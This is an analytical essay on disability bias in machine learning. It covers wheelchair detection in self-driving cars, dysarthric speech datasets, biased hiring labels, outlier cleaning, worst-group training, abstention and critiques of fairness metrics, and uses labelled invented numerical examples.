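The evidence about vehicles is much weaker. In 2019 Guo and colleagues suggested that a self-driving car trained on data without wheelchair users might fail to identify them as something to avoid, or misjudge their speed and path. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to test. According to Disability Rights UK, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has raised a similar concern about the variety of wheelchairs and mobility scooters. Deitz writes in *Outlier bias* that autonomous vehicles and delivery robots have already failed to recognize wheelchair riders.

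Researchers could test whether better data closes the gap by training the same detector with and without extra footage of wheelchair users, then comparing how many wheelchair users each version misses. Speech researchers have done something similar. For wheelchair users, the argument is still based mostly on predictions and incidents.

The incident that critics cite most often is the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle when an Uber test car hit her in Arizona. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019), in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, recount that in the last 5.6 seconds the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". They ask whether it would also have misclassified someone in a wheelchair. It might have, but investigators also found that the software failed to recognize pedestrians outside crosswalks, which seems more like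 a bad design assumption than a shortage of training images.

The best-known story about wheelchairs comes from Jutta Treviranus's *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), which describes a friend called Adam. He has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He is faster than most pedestrians, and his path can look erratic. Strangers sometimes grab the wheelchair at a crossing, turn it round and push him back onto the sidewalk. Treviranus predicts that machines are unlikely to understand Adam any better, but doesn't report a test.

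Treviranus did report such a test in an October 2018 blog post, quoted by Whittaker and colleagues. She showed models designed to guide vehicles footage of a friend who moves this way, described here as a woman, and "they all chose to run her over". The developers told her the models were immature. When she later tried smarter ones, they ran her friend over "with greater confidence".

*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-wrote, mentions the same friend, or someone very like her, as an example of someone a vehicle must recognize, but it doesn't mention a test. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) repeats the story as anecdotal evidence and cites the 2018 post. So the reported test has a single source, and the quoted passage doesn't name the models or give the number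 of trials or the confidence scores. Treviranus's explanation is that the models had learned the average behavior of wheelchairs, but she writes that she "can only presume" this.

Her explanation is plausible, though. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a wheelchair will move the way it faces with a standard formula for small samples:

(wheelchairs seen moving forwards + 1) ÷ (wheelchairs seen + 2)

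After eight wheelchairs, all moving forwards, the estimated chance that the next one will move forwards is 9 ÷ 10 = 90%. After 998, it is 999 ÷ 1,000 = 99.9%. If 10 wheelchairs in a sample of 1,000 had moved backwards, the estimate would still be about 99%. That is accurate for wheelchairs in general, but it leads to the wrong prediction whenever Treviranus's friend crosses a road backwards.

Whittaker and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "no amount of 'additional data' can solve this problem". More footage of ordinary wheelchair use won't help, but footage of people pushing backwards with their feet might, if the model can also use the position of someone's feet or the last second of movement to tell the two apart. The speech results also count against the general claim, because the people whom the software understood least gained the most.

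### Does variety defeat balancing?

IBM had to balance only a few broad groups, but Trewin thinks disability has too many forms and degrees for that approach to work easily. Whittaker and colleagues agree that adding categories to a dataset won't ensure that disabled people are represented.

Balancing a dataset is difficult if it means filling every category of condition and intelligibility. Speech-language pathologists rate the intelligibility of the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings on a seven-point scale. Five conditions at seven levels make 35 categories, so the 369 training speakers would provide about ten for each if they were spread evenly. The spread was very uneven, and people with Parkinson's supplied 73.4% of the training speech because the Project was recruiting only them when it made most of the recordings. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision*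 (2026) shows that the ratings were also heavily concentrated at the mildest level.

The collection has since grown to 959 speakers, according to *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026). An even spread would still put only 27 speakers in each category, without accounting for anyone who has two conditions.

But a model doesn't need extensive data on every condition, because people with different conditions can have similar speech. In the 2025 competition, the top five systems cut errors by 56% for people with ALS and 41% for people with Parkinson's, even though Parkinson's dominated the training data. Zheng and colleagues think this may be because the ALS speakers in the test varied less. The test set had too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke to report their results separately, so it is unclear from the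 competition whether the smallest groups benefited as much.

Maitreya Shah, a blind lawyer and researcher, told the Harvard Gazette that algorithms that leave out disability data may discriminate against disabled people, but that dividing the data into categories still misses many of them. The gaps in these categories seem less serious for training than for testing. A speech recognizer can learn from a recording and its transcript without the speaker's diagnosis. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, one tuned model did equally well with correct and incorrect clinical descriptions of the speakers, and another gained only slightly from correct ones. Testers still need some categories to find out whom a system serves badly.

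Data preparation can also remove the people who make a dataset varied. Trewin and colleagues warn that developers cleaning a dataset may mistake unusual people's data for measurement errors and delete it. Combining sources can exclude people too. For example, a database that pairs photographs with fingerprints may drop anyone who has no fingers.

### What more data can't repair

Every new speech recording can come with a correct transcript, but in hiring the "correct answer" is often just what a recruiter decided. Suppose 40% of disabled applicants could do a job, but prejudiced recruiters marked only 20% as suitable. A model trained on those decisions would estimate that roughly 20% are suitable.

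| Disabled applicants in the data | Likely range of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9% to 31% |
| 500 | 16% to 24% |
| 5,000 | 19% to 21% |

More records make the model more certain of the wrong figure. Trewin and colleagues give the example of a deaf applicant who would be the first person at an organization to use a sign-language interpreter. A model that learns from the current workforce will probably reject that applicant, and adding more years of the same hiring records wouldn't help. The employer would need better labels, perhaps from work samples. (Adding examples to a language model's post-training data is different, because developers can choose what the new examples say.)

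Road footage can have bad labels too. Whittaker and colleagues quote the disability scholar Karen Nakamura, who suggests that the people training vehicle systems may themselves fail to recognize wheelchair users.

More data can partly make up for an inaccessible test. The earlier model trained on past recruits scored everyone who took 70 minutes at 42%, partly because only five of those 100 people used screen readers. Suppose the employer found 95 more screen-reader users who had taken 70 minutes, and 80% of the enlarged group were good at the job. The score for anyone who took 70 minutes would rise to

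(80 + 38) ÷ 195 = 61%

which is above the threshold of one half. Screen-reader users would now get through, but so would the other slow applicants, only 40% of whom were good at the job.

However, no amount of data can recover what the test failed to record. If a question freezes whenever someone uses a braille display, everyone who uses one scores zero on that question, whether or not they know the answer. The employer couldn't find out who knew the answer by collecting more of these scores, and would have to fix the question.

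Other systems measure something that has little to do with ability. In 2019 HireVue was selling software that analyzed applicants' facial movements and tone of voice in video interviews. It built its models of a successful worker from employees the client had rewarded and promoted. Critics cited by Whittaker and colleagues said the software discriminated against many people who were deaf or blind, had a speech disorder or had survived a stroke.

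More videos of disabled people might make hiring software better at reading their faces. But Whittaker and colleagues say no scientific evidence connects facial features or tone of voice with competence at work. If they are right, software that read everyone's face equally well would still be a poor way to choose staff. HireVue also held a patent on a system for identifying disabled people from their speech and mannerisms, and more recordings of disabled people could make such a system more accurate.

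### What it costs to be in the data

People who supply data give up some privacy, because removing names does little to hide someone with an unusual record. Trewin and colleagues' examples include the only wheelchair user in a neighborhood and the only person there who has colostomy bags delivered. A company could protect these people by deleting their records, but a model already has the fewest examples of people like them.

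Contributing recordings is also work. Each of the 369 training speakers in the 2025 competition supplied an average of 356 recordings, totaling 47 minutes. That is a lot to ask of someone whose condition makes speaking tiring. Employees of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all sell products that use speech recognition, co-wrote the competition paper. If companies like these don't pay the people who record speech for them, disabled people are doing unpaid work for their products.

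Labeling data can be paid work, but disabled people may have trouble getting it. Whittaker and colleagues report that platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk have rejected disabled workers who couldn't pass a CAPTCHA or who worked more slowly than average.

Google's Project Euphonia has collected 1.2 million recordings of disordered speech, and human reviewers have corrected the transcripts of 350,000 of them (Jiang, Tobin and colleagues, 2024, *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*). The project also holds detailed information about more than 75% of its speakers, including over 40 labels for characteristics of their speech. These labels could help researchers find out which speakers a system fails, but they also describe a person's impairment in detail.

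The Speech Accessibility Project reduces some of these risks. It recruited speakers with the help of patient advocacy groups, under the supervision of a university ethics board. Teams in the competition had to sign a data agreement. They received the training recordings but not the test recordings, and the organizers tested the submitted models on a private server. The privacy of the speakers in the training recordings still depends on everyone keeping to the agreement.

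Trewin and colleagues describe two ways to give contributors more control. Under a proposed international standard, people would declare which personal data they were willing to share, with whom, for what purpose and for how long. Companies would have to declare which data they needed and which were optional. In a data cooperative, members would govern the use of their data and share any profits. The cooperative could also bargain over payment, which a single contributor can rarely do. But neither arrangement makes it easy to withdraw, because deleting a recording doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

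Moura opposes using synthetic data as a substitute for better data about disabled people, and wants protection for those who choose to share less. That protection matters especially for vehicles, because a wheelchair user who declines to appear in a company's training footage may still have to cross the road in front of its cars.

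## Can systems be made to handle outliers better?

Even with much more footage of wheelchair users, someone who pushes a wheelchair backwards with their feet will still be an outlier, a case far from the common patterns in the data a system learned from. Developers can change how a system treats outliers. The methods they have tried can help groups of unusual people, but they do much less for a person unlike everyone else.

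### How outliers come to harm

Developers usually clean a dataset before they train a model on it. One common rule deletes any value more than three standard deviations from the average. In the voice-assistant example, 995 speakers pause for 0.3 seconds between words and five pause for 1.3 seconds. The average is 0.305 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.07 seconds. The five slower speakers are 14 standard deviations above the average, so the rule deletes all of their values.

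It would do the same if they paused for only a tenth of a second longer than everyone else. When the people within each group are identical and the smaller group makes up a share p of the data, its distance from the average is

√((1 − p) ÷ p) standard deviations

The size of the difference doesn't appear in this formula. Only the size of the group matters, and the rule deletes any group that makes up less than 10% of the data. (Real speakers vary within each group, which makes the rule more lenient.)

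Deleting the five speakers hardly changes the assistant's waiting time, which falls from 0.305 seconds to 0.3. But if the developer cleans the test data with the same rule, the assistant will get a perfect result, because the test will no longer include anyone it interrupts.

Trewin and colleagues suggest choosing some outliers at the start of a project and bringing them into the team, so that someone asks at every stage what will happen to data like theirs. They also point out that an outlier's data can look ordinary but resemble the wrong group's. For example, someone who knows the material but has trouble typing may take as long on a test as many people who don't know the answers, so no rule based on distance from the average would pick this person out.

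Even if outliers remain in the data after cleaning, the trained model can still work poorly for them. Training usually minimizes the average error, which can be low even when the model makes large errors for a small number of people.

| | Error rate, majority (95%) | Error rate, minority (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 40% | 6.75% |
| Model B | 7% | 20% | 7.65% |

Training to minimize average error selects model A, because it makes 675 mistakes among 10,000 people and B makes 765. Choosing B would prevent 100 mistakes about the minority but add 190 about the majority.

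The gap can also widen over time. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that people tend to stop using a system that works badly for them, so the next version is trained on less data about people like them. They simulated two groups that started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations left one group with slightly less data, and after 500 rounds of retraining that group had almost disappeared. A voice assistant could lose its users with speech impairments in the same way.

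Anomaly detectors look for outliers, often to catch fraud. Guo and colleagues note that many systems use how long someone takes on a task to tell real users from bots, or honest online workers from spammers. Screen readers, switch controls, tremor and dyslexia can make that time unusual. Suppose a platform has 10,000 workers, 50 of whom use screen readers, and it suspends the 100 workers (1%) with the most unusual times. If 40 of those 100 use screen readers, the platform has suspended 80% of its screen-reader users and 0.6% of everyone else. Because the cutoff is a fixed percentage, the platform would suspend 100 people even if nobody cheated.

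Guo and colleagues offer this mostly as a hypothesis and don't report how often false flags occur, although Amazon Mechanical Turk has reportedly rejected disabled workers for being slow. A platform could avoid much of the problem by including a few questions it already knows the answers to. If a worker answers those correctly, an unusual completion time is little evidence of spam.

Security systems don't have such an easy alternative. Trewin and colleagues give the example of someone whose altered gait may be due to a prosthesis rather than a hidden weapon. They suggest that the system could list both explanations for the guard. That is better than an alarm alone, but the guard may still stop people because of how they walk.

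### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training replaces the average with the result for whichever group does worst. The developer looks for the model θ that minimizes

R_max(θ) = max over groups k of R_k(θ)

where R_k(θ) is the average loss, such as the error rate, for group k. Model A's worst group has an error rate of 40% and model B's has 20%, so this method picks B. The idea draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them, though Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, argues that Rawls's approach brings a bias against disabled people with it.

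Developers often don't know who belongs to which group, and Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method for that situation. For a chosen threshold η, it minimizes the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

Anyone whose loss is below η counts as 0. With η set at 1, a person with a loss of 2 counts as 1, and a person with a loss of 4 counts as 9. Training therefore concentrates on the people the current model serves worst, whoever they are.

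With the right settings, the method limits the loss of every group that makes up at least a share α of the population. This requires guarding against every reweighting of the data within a distance of (1/α − 1)². That distance is 19² = 361 for a group that makes up 5% of the population, and 199² = 39,601 for one that makes up 0.5%, as assistive-technology users do in the hiring example. The guarantee for very small groups can therefore be too loose to be very useful.

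Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete software trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets with the software's help and rate the software, then used the answers to simulate what would happen over time. For African-American English, the minority dialect in the simulation, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people who would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority. The result is encouraging, but participants copied assigned tweets, and the experiment didn't involve disability.

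The method can also make two groups equal without serving either well. In the voice-assistant example, it would set the waiting time to 0.8 seconds, the same poor compromise that rebalancing the data produces.

Hashimoto and colleagues say their approach is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the people it protects may not be the ones who face discrimination. The same objection surely applies to hiring.

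### Giving rare cases more weight

In *We Count*, Treviranus describes people with lived experience of disability as "the stress testers of our systems". She proposes making learning systems give more weight to rare cases. In slides published by Funktionsrätt Sverige (2019), a Swedish federation of disability organizations, she uses the phrase "lawnmower of justice", which suggests cutting the top off a bell curve so that the most common cases count for less.

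The simplest version multiplies each person's loss by a weight. If the voice assistant's five slower speakers get a weight of w and everyone else gets 1, the waiting time that minimizes squared error is

(995 × 0.3 + 5w × 1.3) ÷ (995 + 5w)

A weight of 10 raises it only from 0.305 to 0.35 seconds. To give the two groups equal influence, each slow speaker needs a weight of 199, which again produces 0.8 seconds.

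Such large weights make the model depend heavily on a few recordings. A weighted average of these 1,000 speakers is about as precise as an unweighted average of 20, according to a standard formula, (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights). The weights also magnify errors in those few recordings. If a faulty microphone added ten seconds to one slow speaker's pause, the waiting time would rise by a hundredth of a second without weights and by one second with them.

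Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give more weight to bad data, which can easily look like a badly served minority. Data cleaning carries the opposite risk, because it treats unusual people as errors. They leave open whether any algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. If there are only a few such records, a person could check each one before deciding whether to delete it or give it more weight.

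Treviranus expects systems designed for diversity to respond better to the unexpected, detect risk, adapt to change and work in new contexts, and says they may reduce disparity. The nearest measured support comes from Hashimoto and colleagues. In one of their simulations, accuracy for the minority stayed at 75% even when the minority made up only 1% of the data. But their method gives weight to people with high losses, who aren't always rare, because common cases can also be hard for a model and rare ones easy. They show that changing the weights can help a small group, but they don't test Treviranus's broader claims about risk and change.

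### A person unlike anyone else

Neither method reliably helps someone who is unusual even within the minority. Suppose 50 wheelchair users appear in a vehicle's training data, and 49 of them move forwards. A model that recognizes all 49 but always fails on the person who moves backwards has an error rate of 2% for wheelchair users. That is far below the majority's error rate in either model A or model B, so worst-group training would prioritize reducing another group's errors.

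The developer could treat this person as a group of one. In a dataset of 1,000 people, the method would then concentrate on the single largest loss, which might come from a mislabeled image. Even if that loss came from the right person, the model might learn to recognize one video but not the same movement on another street. If the data includes nobody who moves this way, the method has no example to give weight to.

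Treviranus's Inclusive Design Research Centre advises against relying on AI for people or situations outside the range of its training data. Following this advice requires a way to detect such cases. The centre also recommends reporting the lowest accuracy for any subgroup alongside the average.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Many systems can report how confident they are. With abstention, the system decides only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. The hiring model that learned from past recruits gave everyone who took 70 minutes a score of 42%. If the employer referred all scores between 40% and 60%, a recruiter would look at all of these applicants and might notice that some had used a screen reader.

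Letting a model abstain when it is unsure works only if it is unsure when it is wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes models that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then confidently miss patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment. A hiring model that had learned to treat slowness as ignorance could be just as confident when it misjudged a screen-reader user.

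| Invented example | Non-disabled applicants | Disabled applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Model confident and right | 80 | 30 |
| Model confident and wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Model unsure, would have been right | 10 | 15 |
| Model unsure, would have been wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Accuracy if the model decides every case | 90% | 45% |
| Accuracy on the cases it keeps | 80 ÷ 85 = 94% | 30 ÷ 70 = 43% |

Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low raises accuracy for non-disabled applicants and lowers it for disabled applicants. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstention raises accuracy for a group if the model is right about at least half of that group and lowers it otherwise.

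The researchers also tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, none of them about disability. Average accuracy improved on all five. In a task identifying hair color in photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the model abstained more. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 65% to 75% when the model declined half the cases. But accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

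These figures don't include the outcomes of the cases that the model refers to recruiters. In the invented example, if recruiters judged every referred case correctly, overall accuracy would rise to 95% for non-disabled applicants and 60% for disabled applicants, and the gap would shrink from 45 points to 35. If recruiters did no better than a coin toss, disabled applicants would gain nothing. So abstention can still help overall, but only if reviewers are good at judging the cases that are hard for the model.

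Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they first trained a model to perform well on the worst-off group, letting it abstain improved accuracy for every group. But their version of this training needs group labels, and many disabled people don't disclose their disability.

The later paper *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical lender to show that the burden of referral can also be uneven. Uncertain predictions tend to cluster in under-represented groups, so members of those groups are more likely to wait longer and be subject to the varying judgment of individual loan officers. Two equally creditworthy people can go through different processes because the model has seen fewer people like one of them. In the table, 30 of the 100 disabled applicants go to a recruiter, compared with 15 of the others. If interview slots fill up while they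 wait, even a favorable review may come too late. A reviewer may also ask why an applicant was slow on a test, and an honest answer could mean disclosing a disability.

Referral rates don't have to differ greatly between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how pupils will answer questions, with the overall abstention rate set at 20%. The rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%. They varied more by age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The study didn't report results by disability.

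*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes existing methods for usually checking fairness only across broad groups. The method it proposes abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both a yes and a no as the consistent answer for a subgroup, so it doesn't abstain merely because a subgroup is small. But five screen-reader users would seldom provide that much evidence, so the system would probably still make decisions about them.

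Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the human decision-maker every prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow. They think British equality law is more likely to accept this than abstention, because everyone still gets the benefit of a prediction. They don't claim that it leads to better decisions, since people often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong. Wrong predictions with high confidence scores get no flag, so applicants also need a way to ask for a review themselves. Trewin and colleagues recommend letting people dispute a decision and correct the data behind it.

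### Specialized and personalized models

A person can't easily step in every time a voice assistant's confidence score is low. Developers can instead build a specialized model for a group, such as people who stutter, or a personalized model for one speaker.

The gains in speech recognition are large, and personalized models do best. Google's recognizer improved by 33% on read prompts after tuning on disordered speech, which closed only 64% of the gap with personalized models. If both figures describe the same recordings, the personalized models were about 52% better than Google's recognizer before tuning (33 ÷ 0.64). Guo and colleagues noted in 2019 that success with deaf speakers had so far come from custom models for particular users.

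Personalization suits people who are unlike anyone else, because the model learns from their own data. But it also creates extra work, and Guo and colleagues worry about a two-tier system in which AI works immediately for most people and others have to train it first. A personalized model can also go out of date. Speech changes as a condition such as ALS progresses, and tremor, which affects gesture recognition, can vary within a day depending on when someone takes their medication. Personalization has no real equivalent in hiring, because an employer has no record of how a new applicant performs in the job.

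A specialized model also has to be used for the right people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 speakers have dysarthria, and a detector sends nine of them to a specialized model, along with 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. The specialized model cuts the error rate for speakers with dysarthria from 30% to 10%, but raises it from 5% to 25% for other speakers. The error rate then falls by 20 percentage points for nine people and rises by the same amount for about 50. Developers can avoid this by training a single model on both kinds of speech, which has worked well in at least one experiment, or by letting people choose the specialized model themselves.

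Automatic routing is risky even when the detector is accurate, because the company then holds an inference about a disability that the speaker may never have agreed to disclose. Trewin and colleagues call such inferences "an ethical minefield". They think it may be acceptable to detect a stutter in order to send a recording to a more accurate recognizer, but using the same detector to evaluate a job applicant could be discriminatory and possibly illegal. The speaker's protection therefore depends on how the company uses the result.

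They suggest that any system that detects such attributes may need to show people what it has inferred, make the inference optional and let them challenge it. They also want members of the affected group involved from the start, partly so that developers don't waste time on approaches that turn out to be unfair, hard to deploy widely or open to legal challenge.

Some systems can let users choose a setting instead of inferring what they need. A setting that tells the voice assistant to wait 1.5 seconds before replying would help all five slower speakers, and they wouldn't have to say why they wanted it. A setting can still reveal a disability, as Trewin and colleagues point out about large fonts and video captions, so the assistant should store it on the user's device and keep it out of the data the company uses for anything else.

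## What injustice can pass these tests?

Better data and better handling of outliers both improve a system that somebody has already decided to build. Bennett and Keyes argue that these remedies treat unfairness as a failure of implementation, as if a system would be just once developers had fixed its faults. They think a system can work equally well for everyone and still leave disabled people worse off. Part of their case rests on four limits of fairness, which they take from Hoffmann's *Where fairness fails* (2019):

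1. Fairness tries to raise the position of disadvantaged people without saying what should happen to other people's privileges.
2. It needs well-defined traits, so that a system knows whom to compare.
3. It has usually dealt with one contested identity at a time, although many people face several kinds of disadvantage that interact.
4. It looks at particular goods, such as jobs, although the standards that exclude people apply across their whole lives.

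Hoffmann's three criticisms come from critiques of American antidiscrimination law. The law tends to focus on a "bad actor" who directly caused a harm, and work on algorithms often does the same with "bad data" or a "bad algorithm". The law also tends to consider race or sex separately and to address disadvantage but not privilege. It concentrates on rights, opportunities and resources, which leaves out harms to dignity. When Google returned degrading results for the search "black girls", for example, no scarce good was being distributed.

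Hoffmann calls Kearns and colleagues' search for badly treated subgroups an improvement on testing one identity at a time, but says it still takes the categories as given, without examining how institutions create and rank them.

Hoffmann also points out that equal error rates can hide unequal harm, because better-off people have more time and money to contest a mistake. Suppose an employer wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants, disabled and non-disabled alike, and takes appeals only by phone. If 60% of the wrongly rejected non-disabled applicants win an appeal but only 20% of the disabled ones do, 4% of suitable non-disabled applicants and 8% of suitable disabled ones stay rejected. A test of only the first decisions would find no gap. Measuring again after the appeals easily fixes this, so it is a fairly weak objection to statistics.

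The legal criticism fits disability less well than race. Hoffmann discusses only American debates about antidiscrimination, and disability law already requires some employers to change a test or a building. The limits Hoffmann describes also aren't, by Hoffmann's own account, absolute or impossible to overcome. Bennett and Keyes need examples of injustice that would remain even if a system passed a well-designed fairness test, and they offer two.

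### An accurate autism detector

Researchers have built computer vision systems that try to detect autism from children's facial expressions, how much emotion they show and any repetitive behavior. The usual aim is to diagnose children earlier. Existing diagnoses are skewed by gender, race, class and geography, so a system trained on them could miss autistic girls or children from ethnic minorities. The standard remedy would be a more diverse dataset.

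Suppose the remedy works, and the system detects 90% of autistic children in every group. A school district used to give extra help to any child whose teachers asked for it, but now requires a positive result from the system. Of 1,000 autistic children, 100 no longer qualify. The system misses the same share of autistic children of each sex and race, so it passes a test of equal true-positive rates.

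This is roughly what Bennett and Keyes mean by medical gatekeeping. The detector adds technical authority to psychiatrists' existing authority, and what the patient says counts for less. Comparing autistic girls with autistic boys can't reveal this, because it affects both groups in the same way. Bennett and Keyes say people suffer this injustice because they are patients, not because they are autistic. A more accurate detector would reduce the number of children the district turns away, but it could make those it still turns away even less likely to challenge the result successfully.

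Bennett and Keyes also question whether an earlier diagnosis is better. A diagnosis can lead to harmful behavioral therapies, and they cite parents who killed autistic children in so-called mercy killings. They conclude that a system which supplies the label without regard to these harms "might well be considered death too". That conclusion goes much too far, because they don't estimate how often a diagnosis leads to harm, and for some children it leads to support. Researchers could partly answer whether earlier diagnosis helps on balance by following children diagnosed at different ages.

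The argument about gatekeeping doesn't depend on the answer. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, point to clinical work that starts from people's needs and experiences instead of diagnostic categories. A school that did this would ask what help a child needs, and an error by the detector would harm the child much less. They also criticize systems that train autistic people to maintain eye contact. Such a system could succeed equally often with every group and still teach something that many autistic people don't want to learn.

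### A vision aid that works for its users

The second example is software that tells blind people what or who is in front of them. Fairness tests are useful here too, because object recognition has often failed on items found in poorer or non-Western homes. Bennett and Keyes have two worries that better recognition would not remove.

One injustice that can pass these tests is software taking over judgments that its user used to make. A person using a white cane interprets the information it provides, whereas an app that announces "your colleague is smiling" has already interpreted the scene for them. Bennett and Keyes say that people frequently defer to technology even when other information contradicts it.

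*Cripping AI* gives some reason to doubt that blind users are so deferential. It reports that they often interpret a system's output as part of a task, such as searching for a photo or reading a document, rather than taking it at face value. Both accounts are plausible, because some outputs are easier to check than others. A blind person listening to a phone bill may notice that the total makes no sense, but has few ways to check whether a silent stranger is smiling. An average accuracy score gives a misread total and a misread smile the same weight.

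The other worry is surveillance. Software that identifies people for a blind user as they enter a room can do the same for a sighted person or a police officer. Making it equally accurate for every race also makes it better at tracking people of every race. In 2019, Bennett and Keyes warned that companies might justify such technology by its usefulness to blind people, and that anyone who objected might be shamed.

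A 2026 case comes close to such an injustice. MacRumors (2026), relaying a New York Times report, described an internal Meta document about Name Tag, a face-recognition feature for the company's smart glasses. Meta had planned to release Name Tag to attendees of a conference for the blind before offering it to the public, but the conference release never happened. According to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*, the company expected privacy advocates to be busy with other issues.

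WIRED later found that Meta had put much of the system into its Meta AI app. The code could turn faces into biometric signatures and compare them with a database on the user's device. If it didn't recognize a face, it cropped the image and stored it for later processing. Meta never enabled the feature for the public and removed the code libraries after the report.

These accounts don't establish why Meta chose that conference, and wanting blind people to try the feature first would be a reasonable motive. But even if Name Tag had worked perfectly for every attendee, a comparison between users would have left out the bystanders they looked at. A version that recognized only people who had consented would keep much of the benefit for blind users and avoid most of the surveillance.

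### Fair shares of an unusable test

Lundgard explains how a fairness test can miss an injustice. Every principle for sharing things out has a measure (what to share) and a rule (how to share it). "Equal accuracy" has accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule. Researchers tend to combine the two into a "fairness metric" and argue mostly about the rule. Worst-group training, for example, replaces equality with a rule that favors the worst-off group, but it usually keeps accuracy or something similar as the measure.

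His main example is an online job platform that searches CVs and sends promising candidates a timed skills test. He supposes the platform distributes these tests fairly between groups. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which all candidates are equally qualified and the test doesn't work with screen readers.

| Candidates | Number | Received a test | Able to complete it |
|---|---|---|---|
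| Non-disabled | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 900 (10%) |
| Disabled, no screen reader | 800 | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Disabled, screen reader | 200 | 20 (10%) | 0 |

The platform is perfectly fair if fairness is measured by the number of tests each user receives. Sending screen-reader users twice as many wouldn't help, because they would get 40 tests they can't complete, so the platform needs a different measure.

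Counting usable tests is an obvious improvement, but the tester would also have to count screen-reader users separately. Disabled candidates as a whole can complete tests at 0.8 times the non-disabled rate, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule, even if screen-reader users complete them at a much lower rate.

The argument so far is that the tests should count something else. Lundgard thinks the problem is more fundamental, and he draws his reasons from a long dispute in political philosophy.

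### What equal accuracy lets people do

In a 1979 lecture, Amartya Sen criticized John Rawls for measuring justice by the resources people have. Rawls's list of resources included rights and opportunities as well as income, but Sen argued that it still left out "what these good things do to human beings".

Suppose two people each have $2,000 a month, and one of them has to spend $600 of it on personal assistance. Their incomes are equal, but that person has $600 less for everything else. The natural remedy is to change the rule and give them another $600, which works when money can buy what is missing. But if a station has no ramp, a wheelchair user can't board the train no matter how many tickets they can afford. Lundgard adds that extra money can be insulting if it suggests that disability is a pitiful loss that calls for compensation.

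Sen proposed measuring capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to do and be things they value, such as getting to work or talking with friends. On this view, resources matter only for what people can do with them.

Lundgard argues that accuracy is like a resource in this respect. Suppose live captions get five words in 100 wrong. A hearing viewer who can also listen to the speaker corrects four of the five. A deaf viewer, relying on context, corrects one. The captions are equally accurate for both, but the deaf viewer is left with four errors per 100 words and the hearing viewer with one. For both to follow what the speaker said, the deaf viewer needs more accurate captions.

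Sometimes more accuracy might not help. Hashimoto and colleagues improved autocomplete for African-American English, but Lundgard notes that they didn't collect demographic information about the people who rated it. Speakers of the dialect might find better predictions convenient, or they might find it offensive for a phone company to imitate them, and the accuracy score doesn't show which.

### Can anyone measure capabilities?

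Defenders of Rawls reply that a measure of justice has to be public, so that anyone can check it and compare one person's position with another's. Income and accuracy meet this condition easily. Measuring capabilities requires much more information, some of it private, and always involves combining several of them.

Lundgard outlines a procedure. The people a system affects choose the relevant capabilities and some indicators of each. Developers can convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them, then redesign the system until everyone reaches a minimum level. The trouble with combining scores shows up with only two capabilities and two invented hiring platforms:

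| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Can complete the test | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Can reach a human recruiter | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Simple average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average if the test counts double | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average if the recruiter counts double | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Either platform can come out ahead, depending on the weights. Setting a separate minimum for each capability would avoid this, though someone would still have to choose the minimum. If it were 0.5, platform B would pass and platform A would fail, whatever the weights. Separate minimums also seem closer to Martha Nussbaum's version of the theory. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her as holding that taking away any central capability violates human dignity, so a high score on one could hardly make up for the loss of another.

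Lundgard accepts that a participatory process may be slow and expensive and may not end in agreement. Institutions can use it for show. People may also leave out capabilities they have never had, so a blind applicant who has only encountered inaccessible tests might not think to ask for a better one. He replies that the machine-learning industry can afford it, and that an open process makes the measure public in a different way. He would also accept a less exact measure if it did more for people's capabilities.

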